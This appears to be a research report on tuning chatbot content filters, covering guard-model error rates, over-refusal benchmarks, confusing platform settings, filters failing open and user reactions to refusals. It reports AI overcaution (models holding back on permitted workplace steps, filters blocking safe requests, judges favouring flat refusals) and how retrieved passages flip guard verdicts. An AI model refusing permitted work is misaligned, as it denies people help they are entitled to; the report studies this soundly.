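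To measure a filter's errors, someone has to label examples. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an error rate, because a rise in blocks could mean more abuse or more mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 conversations is enough to estimate false blocks, but it would contain only about five violations at the rate assumed above, so the company needs many more harmful examples to estimate misses.

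A company can estimate what a support call costs, but any price it put on a harm such as a customer's death would be arbitrary, and so would a threshold based on that price. For such harms, it can instead decide what share of dangerous messages the filter must catch, accept the resulting false blocks, and make each one as harmless as possible. For less serious categories, it can limit false blocks to a share that its support staff can handle. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately for much the same reason, since a combined score doesn't show which kind a filter makes.

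### How often current guard models are wrong

Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven other models on their own test, which contains 3,195 users' requests and 4,338 answers. Many of the safe requests are deliberately close to the line. The table shows how many safe texts several guard models flagged at their default settings, and how much harm each caught when it could flag at most 5% of safe texts:

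| Guard model | Safe requests flagged by default | Safe answers flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit | Harmful answers caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 11.6% | 5.8% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 29.3% | 6.4% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 5.9% | 1.7% | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| Shieldstral | 17.4% | 4.5% | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 5.1% | 8.6% | 62.3% | 31.0% |

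Qwen3Guard, another guard model from Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial texts as violations and its loose mode lets them pass. Switching from loose to strict raised the share of safe requests flagged from 5.9% to 29.3%.

Iris scored well ahead of the other models, but its makers also wrote the test and the policy behind it, so its lead may be smaller on other tests. The false-block rates are probably higher than a shop would see, because few of a shop's customers ask borderline questions. The misses are harder to dismiss. At the 5% limit, Iris missed about a quarter of the harmful requests in the self-harm category, and every other model missed more.

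When Ovalle and colleagues raised the limit on false blocks from 5% to 10% in the test, Iris caught 88.6% of harmful requests instead of 78.6%. For the company with 100,000 conversations, that would mean catching 50 more harmful requests and wrongly blocking 4,975 more harmless ones, again about 100 false blocks for each extra catch.

Wang and Li compared Qwen3Guard's two modes and found that neither was best on every test. On the ToxicChat dataset, the largest version's F1 score was 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis dataset, it was 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Wang and Li attribute such reversals to inconsistent labeling, because the people who built the datasets disagreed about what counts as harmful. A company's own policy may differ from the standards used in both datasets.

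A filter's error rates also depend heavily on the subject. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless ones, and ShieldGemma 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked almost no harmless questions but stopped only 46% of the harmful ones. These results seem to favor ShieldGemma for a pharmacy, but *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models on prompts, written reasoning and answers, lists the ShieldGemma models among those that block large amounts of safe content.

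Some of these differences come from the filters' categories. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three filters on therapy dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the annotated cases and ShieldGemma 1%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. The filter applied its policy correctly, but the policy did not suit conversations meant to give advice. A company that checks which category causes the blocks can fix this in minutes by switching that category off.

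Filters also miss harmful requests on specialised subjects. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the person is asking for help misleading investors or lenders. A general guard model may not flag it. In a *Poly-Guard* (2025) test based on rules for lawyers in Washington, D.C., Amazon's filter wrongly flagged 3.8% of safe requests but found 22% of the violations. Llama Guard 2 found 89%, largely because it flagged nearly everything, including 92.5% of the safe requests.

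All these rates depend on how accurate the underlying labels are. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, had a language model reassess 48,218 texts, mostly from public safety datasets, and checked samples of its decisions by hand. The review changed about 21% of the labels. It changed 9,738 from violation to acceptable and only 341 from acceptable to violation. Many of the original labels had relied on keywords. When a filter correctly passes a text mislabeled as a violation, the result is counted as a miss, and training on such labels will tend to make a filter block too much.

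### Over-refusal tests since XSTest

Early safety tests mostly asked whether a model refused harmful requests, so a model that refused everything could get a perfect score. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, also checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests. According to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. OR-Bench, released in 2024, is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Researchers designed both to test chatbots' own refusals but now use them to test guard models too.

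PGuard's evaluation from November 2026 includes both tests, along with two sets of mostly ordinary requests. Alpaca consists of everyday instructions, and WildChat comes from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the share of users' messages that four guard models blocked:

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
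| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

WildGuard does best on XSTest and worst on OR-Bench, so a company that consulted only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong filter. Neither test predicts how often a filter will block ordinary requests. On Alpaca, all four models blocked well under 1% of requests. The WildChat figures are much higher, but some of those messages may have broken the rules, since people ask ChatGPT for all kinds of things. A parcel service's customers probably write messages more like Alpaca's. A pharmacy's customers ask about overdoses and contraception, so the share of messages blocked there could be considerably higher.

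The older tests are also becoming too easy. Ovalle and colleagues report that, after they remove items whose labels conflict with their policy, many models now score above 95 on several public safety test sets. Newer tests focus more on whether a model can tell good requests from bad ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives 18 leading models 141 prompts about biological research, some harmless and some dual-use, meaning they have possible dangerous uses. It scores each model by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refuses from the share of dual-use prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

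*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests models on actions instead of questions, by asking them whether to go ahead with a step in a workplace task or hold back. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have stopped. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, but a customer assistant that was this cautious about issuing refunds or changing orders would send many routine requests to staff.

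A second check can reduce false blocks without a looser threshold. In another experiment, *PGuard* sent only the texts that its fast filter had flagged to a slower guard model for review. On Alpaca answers, the share blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a test with attempts to trick the model, the review removed most of the false alarms and kept every correct block, although the published figures imply only 62 harmful items. Because the slower model checks only flagged texts, it cannot catch harmful ones that the fast filter has passed. A company can, however, make the fast filter stricter, because the slower model can clear many of the extra false blocks before a customer notices them.

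### How retrieved documents change the verdict

Many customer assistants search the company's documents before they answer, so they can quote the current refund rules or a medicine's leaflet. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The software adds the documents it finds to the customer's question, and a guard model may then receive both.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless text to a request changes a guard model's verdict. Three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models judged 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages should not have affected the verdicts, but they changed 10.9% of them on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changing. When the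 guards judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Unrelated passages also changed verdicts, though often less than relevant ones did.

She and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,569 safe requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but two-thirds of the changes were corrections, so false blocks became less common overall. This is probably because calm, factual text makes the whole bundle look safer. For a company, the effect is similar to loosening the threshold without meaning to, with fewer false blocks and more misses. A pharmacy's documents might have a stronger or weaker effect than Wikipedia, since leaflets are full of warnings about overdoses.

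Two simple remedies did little. In the one model where the comparison was possible, more reasoning reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents made verdicts more stable in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests were for the worse.

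A company can instead send the guard model only the customer's message and the assistant's answer, without the documents. Checking whether the answer matches the refund rules still requires the documents, so that check should run separately. If the documents have to stay in the guard's input, the company should include them when it chooses its threshold, because a threshold that works for questions alone may let too much through once documents are attached.

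## How filters end up looser than intended

After a company decides how strict its filter should be, it has to set that level on a platform, usually by choosing a word such as "low" or "high". The filter can still end up looser than intended. The word may mean the opposite of what the company expects, the filter may be off or out of service, it may cover only part of the assistant, or somebody may have relaxed it to solve another problem.

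### The settings on four platforms

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform for developers, and Copilot Studio is its tool for building assistants with little programming. Bedrock is Amazon's platform, and Gemini is Google's family of models. The table draws on Microsoft's *Configure content filters* and its guide to Copilot Studio, AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and Google's *Safety settings*. The names of Copilot Studio's middle levels come from *Control 1.27* (2026), a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's assistants.

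| Platform | Harm categories | Levels, from loosest to strictest | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Off, High, Medium, Low | Medium |
| Copilot Studio | One level for all harmful content | Lowest, Low, Moderate, High, Highest | High |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | None, Low, Medium, High | The company has to choose |
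| Gemini | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content | Off, Block few, Block some, Block most | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later |

Azure's levels are based on the severity of the harm. In the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers, they are based on the probability that a text is harmful, and in Bedrock on the filter's confidence that it is.

Microsoft publishes sample texts to illustrate its severity levels. "I hate you! You are so stupid." counts as low-severity hate, so Azure's default allows it, which suits a shop with angry customers. A message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice is also low severity, so the default allows it but the strictest setting would block it. Wishes about suicide count as medium, so even the default might block the pharmacy customer who says they no longer want to be here. Microsoft also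 lists medical prescriptions and diagnoses under low-severity sexual content. A pharmacy may well need a looser setting than the strictest one, but someone should choose it deliberately.

### Names that run in opposite directions

A company that moves its assistant from Bedrock to Azure and copies "High" into every category goes from the strictest filter setting to the loosest one that Azure offers without special approval. On Bedrock, the setting is the strength of the filter. High blocks texts that the filter classifies as harmful with low, medium or high confidence, while Low blocks only those classified with high confidence. On Azure, the setting is the lowest severity that the filter blocks, so High blocks only high-severity texts, while Low also blocks those of low and medium severity.

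Microsoft's own documentation confuses a high severity threshold with a strict filter. Its overview of guardrails (its word for sets of filters) and its page of sample texts both label Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". Yet the same tables explain that Low flags everything from low severity upwards and High flags only the most severe content, so Low is the strictest setting. *Configure content filters* describes the settings correctly. Another Microsoft guide advises companies to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward. A team that followed this literally would start with the loosest filter and make it stricter over time.

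The confusion may come from the labels on the sliders in Azure's portal. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails* (2026), a guide for an insurance company's AI team, lists them as "High blocking", "Medium blocking" and "Lowest blocking". High blocking stops everything from low severity upwards, so it is the same as a Low threshold. Two colleagues who agree on "high" could set opposite levels, one with the slider and the other in code.

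In Copilot Studio, a higher moderation level is always stricter, but the levels are on two different scales. According to *Control 1.27*, the setting for the whole assistant has five levels, while the setting for individual prompts has three (Low, Moderate and High). High is therefore the strictest level for a prompt but only the second strictest for the whole assistant. Microsoft's training unit *Generative answers* adds to the confusion by describing the moderation level as a way to determine "how relevant you want the answers". Someone who had read only this might lower the level to get more varied answers, without realising that the setting filters harmful content.

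Some products use clearer names for their filter levels. Gemini's "Block few" and "Block most" are hard to misread, and Google's *Guardrails*, which covers a tool for building customer-facing assistants, lists the tool's levels as Relaxed, Balanced and Strict.

To check the direction of a scale, a team can run the same test texts through a trial copy of the assistant at two levels. If the supposedly stricter level blocks fewer texts, the team has the scale backwards. On Azure, the team can also use Microsoft's sample texts to identify the current level. For example, a filter that passes mild insults but blocks bullying is probably at Medium. The team should try several texts for each level, because the filter can misjudge any one of them.

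### A filter that is off by default

If a company builds on Gemini 2.5 or a later model and doesn't change the settings, all of Gemini's adjustable filters are off. Google justifies this default by citing "the model's inherent safety" and adds that the model's normal behaviour covers most uses.

There is a good case for Google's choice. The model can draw on the whole conversation and respond in more ways than a filter can. When a parent asks about the maximum dose of paracetamol, a model can give the figure with a warning, while a filter can only pass or block the question. Where few customers break the rules, most of a filter's blocks are also likely to be mistakes, as the previous section showed. Protections against content that endangers children stay on whatever the company chooses. Google's choice is probably right for a parcel service whose customers ask where their parcels are.

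The case for relying on the model without a separate filter is weaker for a pharmacy or a toy shop. A separate filter catches some of the harmful text that the model produces, because the two don't always make the same mistakes. Google's documentation for business customers warns that its models can still generate harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. The model's training also reflects what Google considers acceptable, and a toy shop may want something stricter.

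Google Cloud's Off setting also returns no safety ratings, so a company that uses it cannot count what a filter would have blocked. The BLOCK_NONE setting returns the ratings without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it. A company can still test Google's argument by running a sample of its own conversations through a trial copy of the chatbot, with the filter set to "Block some", and having staff read everything the filter stops. If nearly all of it is harmless, Off is a reasonable choice.

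A default can also change when a company upgrades its model. Google's documentation lists Off as the default from gemini-2.5-flash onwards, but an example on the same page still lists blocking at medium and above, probably left over from older models. If so, a company that relied on the old default would have lost its filter when it upgraded, even though nobody changed a setting.

Azure's default filter covers the four harm categories, but the checks that compare answers with source documents and look for personal details in answers are off by default. A company that sees "default filter: on" might wrongly assume that Azure checks for invented refund rules.

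The simplest protection is to set a level for every category explicitly, so the default no longer matters. To test the filter, Microsoft suggests sending text that is clearly over the threshold and looking for a "content_filter" code in the response. The Gemini API returns the error code "safety" in the same situation. A refusal on the screen doesn't show that the filter works, because the model may have declined by itself while the filter was off. On Google Cloud, missing safety ratings are another warning sign.

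### When the filter is down or too slow

A content filter is a separate program, so it can break down while the model keeps working. The platform then has to either withhold the answer (failing closed) or send it unchecked (failing open). Azure fails open. Microsoft says that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering."

The unfiltered answer looks almost like a normal one. It comes with the usual success code (200) and the usual stated reason for ending. The only difference is an error in the content_filter_results part of the response, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, but an assistant will run normally without the check.

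Failing open is often the better choice. Suppose an outage affects 1,000 conversations, of which 0.5% break the rules, the rate assumed in the previous section. If the filter fails open, about five rule-breaking conversations would get through to the model, which would probably refuse some of them anyway. Failing closed would block those five but also turn away the other 995 customers, a poor trade for a parcel service. A company whose assistant discusses medicines may prefer to fail closed, since a single bad answer about an overdose could do far more damage than an hour without chat.

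A company on Azure can decide for itself what happens when the filter returns an error. Its software can hold back the answer and send it to a second filter, or offer the customer a member of staff. This is harder if the assistant shows answers as the model writes them. Some companies also put a gateway, a program that inspects traffic, between their software and the model. One gateway, from the software company WSO2, uses Azure's filter and has a setting for whether texts pass when the filter returns an error. A company that uses this gateway has to check that setting too.

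A team can test whether its assistant fails open before an outage happens by feeding its software a made-up response that contains the error and checking what the customer would get. Once the assistant is live, the software should record every such error and alert staff when the number rises. Without these records, an outage might show up only as a day with unusually few blocks, which staff could mistake for good news.

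### Parts of the assistant that the filter misses

On Azure, a company can now attach one filter to a model and another to an agent, Microsoft's term for an assistant that can also use tools such as an order search. In *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?* (September 2025), Skytt reported finding the option for a model but not for an agent. Microsoft still describes agent filters as a preview, and they apply only to agents built with one of its services.

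An agent uses its model's filter until it has its own, which then replaces the model's completely. Suppose a toy shop has set sexual content to Low, the strictest level, on its model. A developer later gives the agent its own filter to check what the agent sends to the shop's order system. The new filter starts with Microsoft's default controls, so unless the developer changed it, sexual content would probably go back to Medium, even though the model's settings would still show Low.

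In Microsoft's example of the replacement, the model's violence threshold is High and the agent's is Low. The agent's level applies to customers' messages and to final answers. But the agent's filter has no violence check for tools, so nothing scans for violence in what the agent sends to a tool or what comes back. Because the names are reversed, a reader who trusted the labels on the same page would also conclude that the agent's filter is the looser one for messages, when it is actually the stricter one.

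Some checks have no effect on agents. A company can assign its agent a filter that includes the comparison with source documents, but that comparison runs only on models. The settings page may therefore list a check for invented refund rules even though the check never runs on the agent.

The company's software can also bypass the usual filter by mistake. On Azure, each request to the model can specify a filter in the "x-policy-id" header, which overrides the filter attached to the model. If a developer uses this header to set a looser filter during a trial and forgets to remove it, customers will get the looser filter while the portal shows the strict one. Developers can find such cases by searching the code for the header's name.

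In Copilot Studio, exceptions to an assistant's moderation level are usually made for topics, which are conversation paths for subjects such as returns or deliveries. A topic can have its own moderation level, which overrides the assistant's. Microsoft's training exercise leaves an assistant at High and sets one topic to Medium. Each exception may have a good reason, but after a year of them, many customers could be talking to an assistant with looser filters than its main settings page shows.

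A company can set Amazon's content filters to High strength and still block nothing. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* lists separate controls for customers' messages and the chatbot's answers. If the action is set to NONE, the filter reports harmful text but lets it through. This is useful for a trial, but someone has to remember to change the setting afterwards. A company can also disable the check on messages or answers. It then pays nothing for that check, and the check no longer appears in the response, so the company's records don't show that it is missing.

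Filters can also be weaker in some languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. A pharmacy with many Polish-speaking customers might have a filter that works well in English but is much weaker in Polish, even with the same settings.

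Some filters end up too loose because a team reasonably left out checks to keep the chat fast. Microsoft estimates that each filter check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so four could add as much as 0.4 seconds, and it suggests that busy services begin with only the essential controls. A team that leaves out the checks on tools should record that decision, because the assistant may later get tools that matter more, such as one that issues refunds.

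Most of these gaps will not show up on a settings page. To find them, the team needs to list every route through the assistant, including each topic, tool and language, and send the same test texts through each one. It should run these tests in a trial copy set up exactly like the live assistant, using the same chat window as customers. The team should then investigate any route where a clearly harmful text passes without a filter code.

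For topics, *Control 1.27* recommends keeping a list of every assistant and topic with its moderation level, and it describes a program that compares the actual levels with the required ones every day. On Azure, a company can define minimum controls, and Microsoft's compliance tool then checks each deployed model against them. This helps, but the rules cover models, so an agent with a looser filter of its own could run on a model that passes.

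### Loosening a whole category to cure a few false blocks

Companies also loosen filters on purpose but go further than they intended. When customers or colleagues complain about false blocks, the quickest fix for staff is to lower the filter's strictness with a slider.

*Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails* describes an insurer whose sexual-content filter flagged claims containing medical and anatomical terms, and whose check for manipulation attempts blocked ordinary business forms. The guide says descriptions of accidents and injuries are likely to cause similar problems. To reduce these false blocks, it recommends that the insurer block sexual, violent and self-harm content only when it is high-severity, in both messages and answers. The change needs no approval from Microsoft. The guide predicts 70–80% fewer false blocks but does not explain the estimate.

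Part of that reduction would come from the manipulation check, which the guide sets to report suspicious texts without blocking them. Azure's default already lets low-severity texts through, so the rest would have to come from letting medium-severity texts through as well. In Microsoft's definitions, these include requests for instructions for a violent act, advice on self-harm, and bullying that urges someone to hurt themselves. The model may still refuse such requests, but the filter would no longer stop them. The guide is for a tool that insurance staff use to process claims, where few people are likely to write such things. A company that copied these settings into a customer assistant would apply them to anyone who opened the chat.

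The insurer could solve much of its problem with a narrower change. The reported false blocks come from the sexual-content filter and the manipulation check, so the levels for violence and self-harm could stay unchanged until there is evidence for changing them. Azure also has separate thresholds for messages and answers. Much of the anatomical language is in submitted claims, so the insurer could try relaxing the sexual-content filter on messages first, although answers that summarise a claim would repeat some of the same words and might still be blocked.

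In Copilot Studio, the narrowest fix may be to loosen the filter for a single topic. *Troubleshooting*, a companion to *Control 1.27*, recommends lowering the level to Moderate for the one or two affected conversation paths instead of for the whole assistant. A pharmacy could do this for questions about contraception and leave deliveries and complaints at High. The company then has to add the exception to the list of topics, or it will become one of the forgotten ones described above.

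Sometimes the filter for an entire category is too strict for a service. Google gives the example of a company that writes video game dialogue and may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous. False blocks then occur across the whole service, so exceptions for single topics would not help much.

Before a company loosens the filter for a category, it should collect one set of messages that the filter has wrongly blocked and another that it should block. It can then run both sets at the old and new levels. If each set has 40 messages and the new level lets through 35 of the wrongly blocked ones and two of the harmful ones, the change has worked well. If it also lets through 30 of the harmful ones, the company has nearly turned off the filter for that category. The insurer's guide schedules the looser settings and the start of data collection for the same week, which would leave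 the team with little to compare the results against.

After the change, Azure can still report the severity of texts that it does not block, so the company can have someone read a weekly sample of the medium-severity texts that now pass. If they are nearly all injury claims or questions about contraception, the looser level is working as intended. If threats or requests for help with self-harm appear, the company can tighten the relevant category again and leave the others unchanged.

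## How users rate refusals, and whether better wording helps

A company that cannot safely loosen its filter can still word its refusals better. Wording makes a real difference to how people rate a refusal, although they nearly always rate a full answer higher. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose chatbots and measures satisfaction, so it is weaker evidence about trust.

### Refusals in head-to-head votes

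On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes, each on a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test set.

In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it cites a lack of information or ability. In a disclaimer, it mentions either kind of concern but still attempts the task.

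| Reply | Example | Won | Lost | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | The capital of France | 36% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | A warning about gambling, then the betting formula | 38% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | A football line-up, marked as a guess | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | No gold price, for lack of live data | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | No help with hacking a computer | 8% | 51% | 4% |

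The remaining votes were ties. Weaker models might refuse more often and lose for other reasons, so Pasch also ran a regression to estimate the effect of a refusal while holding constant the model, the length of the reply and the opposing reply. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by about 21.

Pasch suggests that people resent ethical refusals more than technical ones because an ethical refusal implies a judgement of the person who asked, while a technical one is about the chatbot's limits. The votes fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because voters did not give reasons.

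A chatbot misleads customers when it presents a company rule as a technical limit. If a pharmacy has forbidden its chatbot to discuss dosages, and the chatbot says it "can't access" that information, the customer may try again an hour later. It would be better to explain what the assistant is for, as in "I can help with orders, products and opening hours." Chatbot Arena offers little evidence about such replies, since its chatbots have no narrow purpose.

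Ethical disclaimers won 27% of votes against normal answers, while ethical refusals won only 4%. Models may add disclaimers mainly to milder requests, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the result supports telling the parent who asks about paracetamol what the maximum dose is and including a warning.

### When people mind refusals less

Pasch ran every prompt that had led to an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged only 30% of them. Many of the others were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the rest. They won most often on prompts about hate (17%) and illegal activity (15%), although only 41 of the refused prompts fell under hate.

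Voters may accept a refusal more readily when they can see a reason for it. But when a request is dangerous, the opposing model is also more likely to refuse, and a refusal can hardly lose to an identically worded one. The comparison of flagged and unflagged prompts does not correct for this, so it probably overstates people's tolerance of refusals.

More detailed ethical refusals also did better. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the subject of the prompt with one 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference, perhaps because "I don't have live prices" needs no further explanation.

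Length is only a rough sign of quality. A longer refusal may contain a reason, an alternative or a lecture, and Pasch's figures do not separate them. A company that only makes its fallback message longer cannot count on a nine-point improvement.

### Five replies to the same question

In an early experiment, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024, *As an AI language model, I cannot*) compared four styles of refusal, both for technical limits and for policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating, and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated refusals that redirected them to something else.

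Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Let Them Down Easy!*, with 480 American participants who gave 3,840 sets of ratings. Each participant asked chatbots eight questions and received replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Every question came with a motive. For example, a participant who asked how to make fire without matches might play a camper, or a criminal who wanted to destroy evidence.

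Half of the replies were full answers. The others took one of four forms:

- A flat refusal gave no reason.
- An explained refusal gave one.
- A redirection declined the request and offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without the useful details, and without mentioning that anything was missing.

The table shows how far each form moved the ratings from those of a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7:

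| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised users' satisfaction ratings by about three-quarters of a point and their transparency ratings by about a point and a half. Partial compliance raised satisfaction by about two points, more than half of what a flat refusal had taken away. For most companies, the effect of giving a reason is the more useful result, because adding a truthful reason takes almost no effort.

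Participants in the experiment asked mild questions about the benefits of a balanced diet, how vaccines work and which classic jokes have lasted. A flat refusal to such a question seems absurd, and even a vague answer contains something useful. The ratings therefore apply best to false blocks, where a customer has asked something harmless. They are weaker evidence about customers who ask for something a company must withhold.

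Zheng and colleagues report that people's motives had almost no effect on their ratings. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched people's expectations about how much the chatbot should share. The second finding is less informative than it seems, because people who have just called a reply disappointing are unlikely to say it matched their expectations.

Users' motives may still have affected how they rated refusals. Zheng and colleagues conclude that refusals upset people with harmful motives more. They try to separate the effect of the motive from the effect of a reply that suits the motive in their regression, but they can't, because they counted every refusal of a harmless request as unsuitable and every refusal of a harmful one as suitable. Adding up the published coefficients gives the opposite result for flat refusals. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, satisfaction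 was about 3.9 points lower when the motive was harmless and 3.3 points lower when it was harmful. For partial compliance, it was about 1.6 points lower in both cases. Most customers have harmless motives, so a company should probably give more weight to the 3.9-point drop.

Zheng and colleagues assigned all the motives and could not check how seriously participants played their parts. Unlike a customer whose prescription has gone missing, a person who pretends to want a fire loses nothing when the chatbot refuses.

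### Why AI judges give a different ranking

Companies often have a language model grade their chatbot's replies because it is cheaper than asking customers, but these models rate refusals more favorably than people do. In Chatbot Arena comparisons, ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, 27% when Llama 3 70B was, and 8% when people voted. Part of the difference is that GPT-4o declared fewer ties, which also raised the win rate of normal answers from 36% to 46%.

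The same bias can affect how models learn to refuse. Developers train models using reward models, programs that score replies so that the model being trained learns to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as judges of replies. These six judges often ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways to withhold an answer, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user had a harmful motive.

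The judges may still be right, since refusing a dangerous request can be the correct response even if it annoys the person who made it. But a company that wants to know whether its refusals irritate customers should ask them, or at least compare the judges' verdicts with a sample of real customer ratings.

### Explanations wear out

A customer who asks an awkward question may be refused several times in one conversation. Nahar and colleagues, whose participants preferred false answers to refusals, also tested whether the number of refusals matters. They showed each of 599 American adults 18 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's answers. Of the five groups, one saw no refusals and the others saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were deliberately false.

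Every refusal used the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical version of it. The reason, where there was one, was that the AI had found too little relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among 18 answers | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

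Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. When they were frequent, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Even the best score in the table is low compared with the scores the published figures imply for false answers (about 3.0) and true ones (about 3.8). Across all 18 answers, people who saw two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied (3.21) than people who saw none (3.38).

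Nahar and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the AI refused, but repetition could also be a cause. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice, and an explanation that sounds considered at first may sound automatic when repeated. Companies' fallback messages may have the same problem, since they repeat word for word each time a filter blocks the customer.

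The software often receives the category that caused a block, so a company can write a separate message for each category. For medical advice, a pharmacy might use "I can't advise on a dose for a particular person, but our pharmacist can", with a button that connects the customer to the pharmacist. The software can also count the blocks in a conversation and offer to connect the customer to a member of staff after the second.

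Some customers will mind refusals more than others. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their need for cognitive closure, the wish for a definite answer instead of uncertainty. Those with a high need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company that relaxes its rules to please these customers may therefore expose them to mistakes they are less likely than others to notice.

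### What current refusals contain

The studies so far suggest that a good refusal gives a reason, avoids blame and offers an alternative. To examine whether models refuse this way, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies in three steps. They first recorded whether the model had done what the user asked fully, partly or not at all, then the reason for any refusal, and finally its wording, such as whether it contained an apology, a criticism or an alternative.

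Models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals. They gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules or policies in 6%, and cited a lack of ability in 1%. If Pasch's voters are typical, models now mostly use the reason people like least. But the prompts were all harmful, so the figures may not apply to refusals of harmless questions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Offers to help with something else were more common, at 55% of refusals, and 39% went on to provide a useful alternative straight away.

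Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic, but around 40% of them still described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people who make these requests may already feel shame, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. A refusal can be safe by every usual measure and still read like a reprimand, so a pharmacy should test these refusals by hand before it launches an assistant.

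### Training models to answer in part

OpenAI has changed its training to produce fewer flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on judging the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intention. In the paper's example, OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

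Under the new method, the model learns to choose among three responses. It answers harmless questions fully. If a subject is sensitive but not forbidden, it gives general information without working instructions. If it cannot safely give even partial help, it declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests an alternative.
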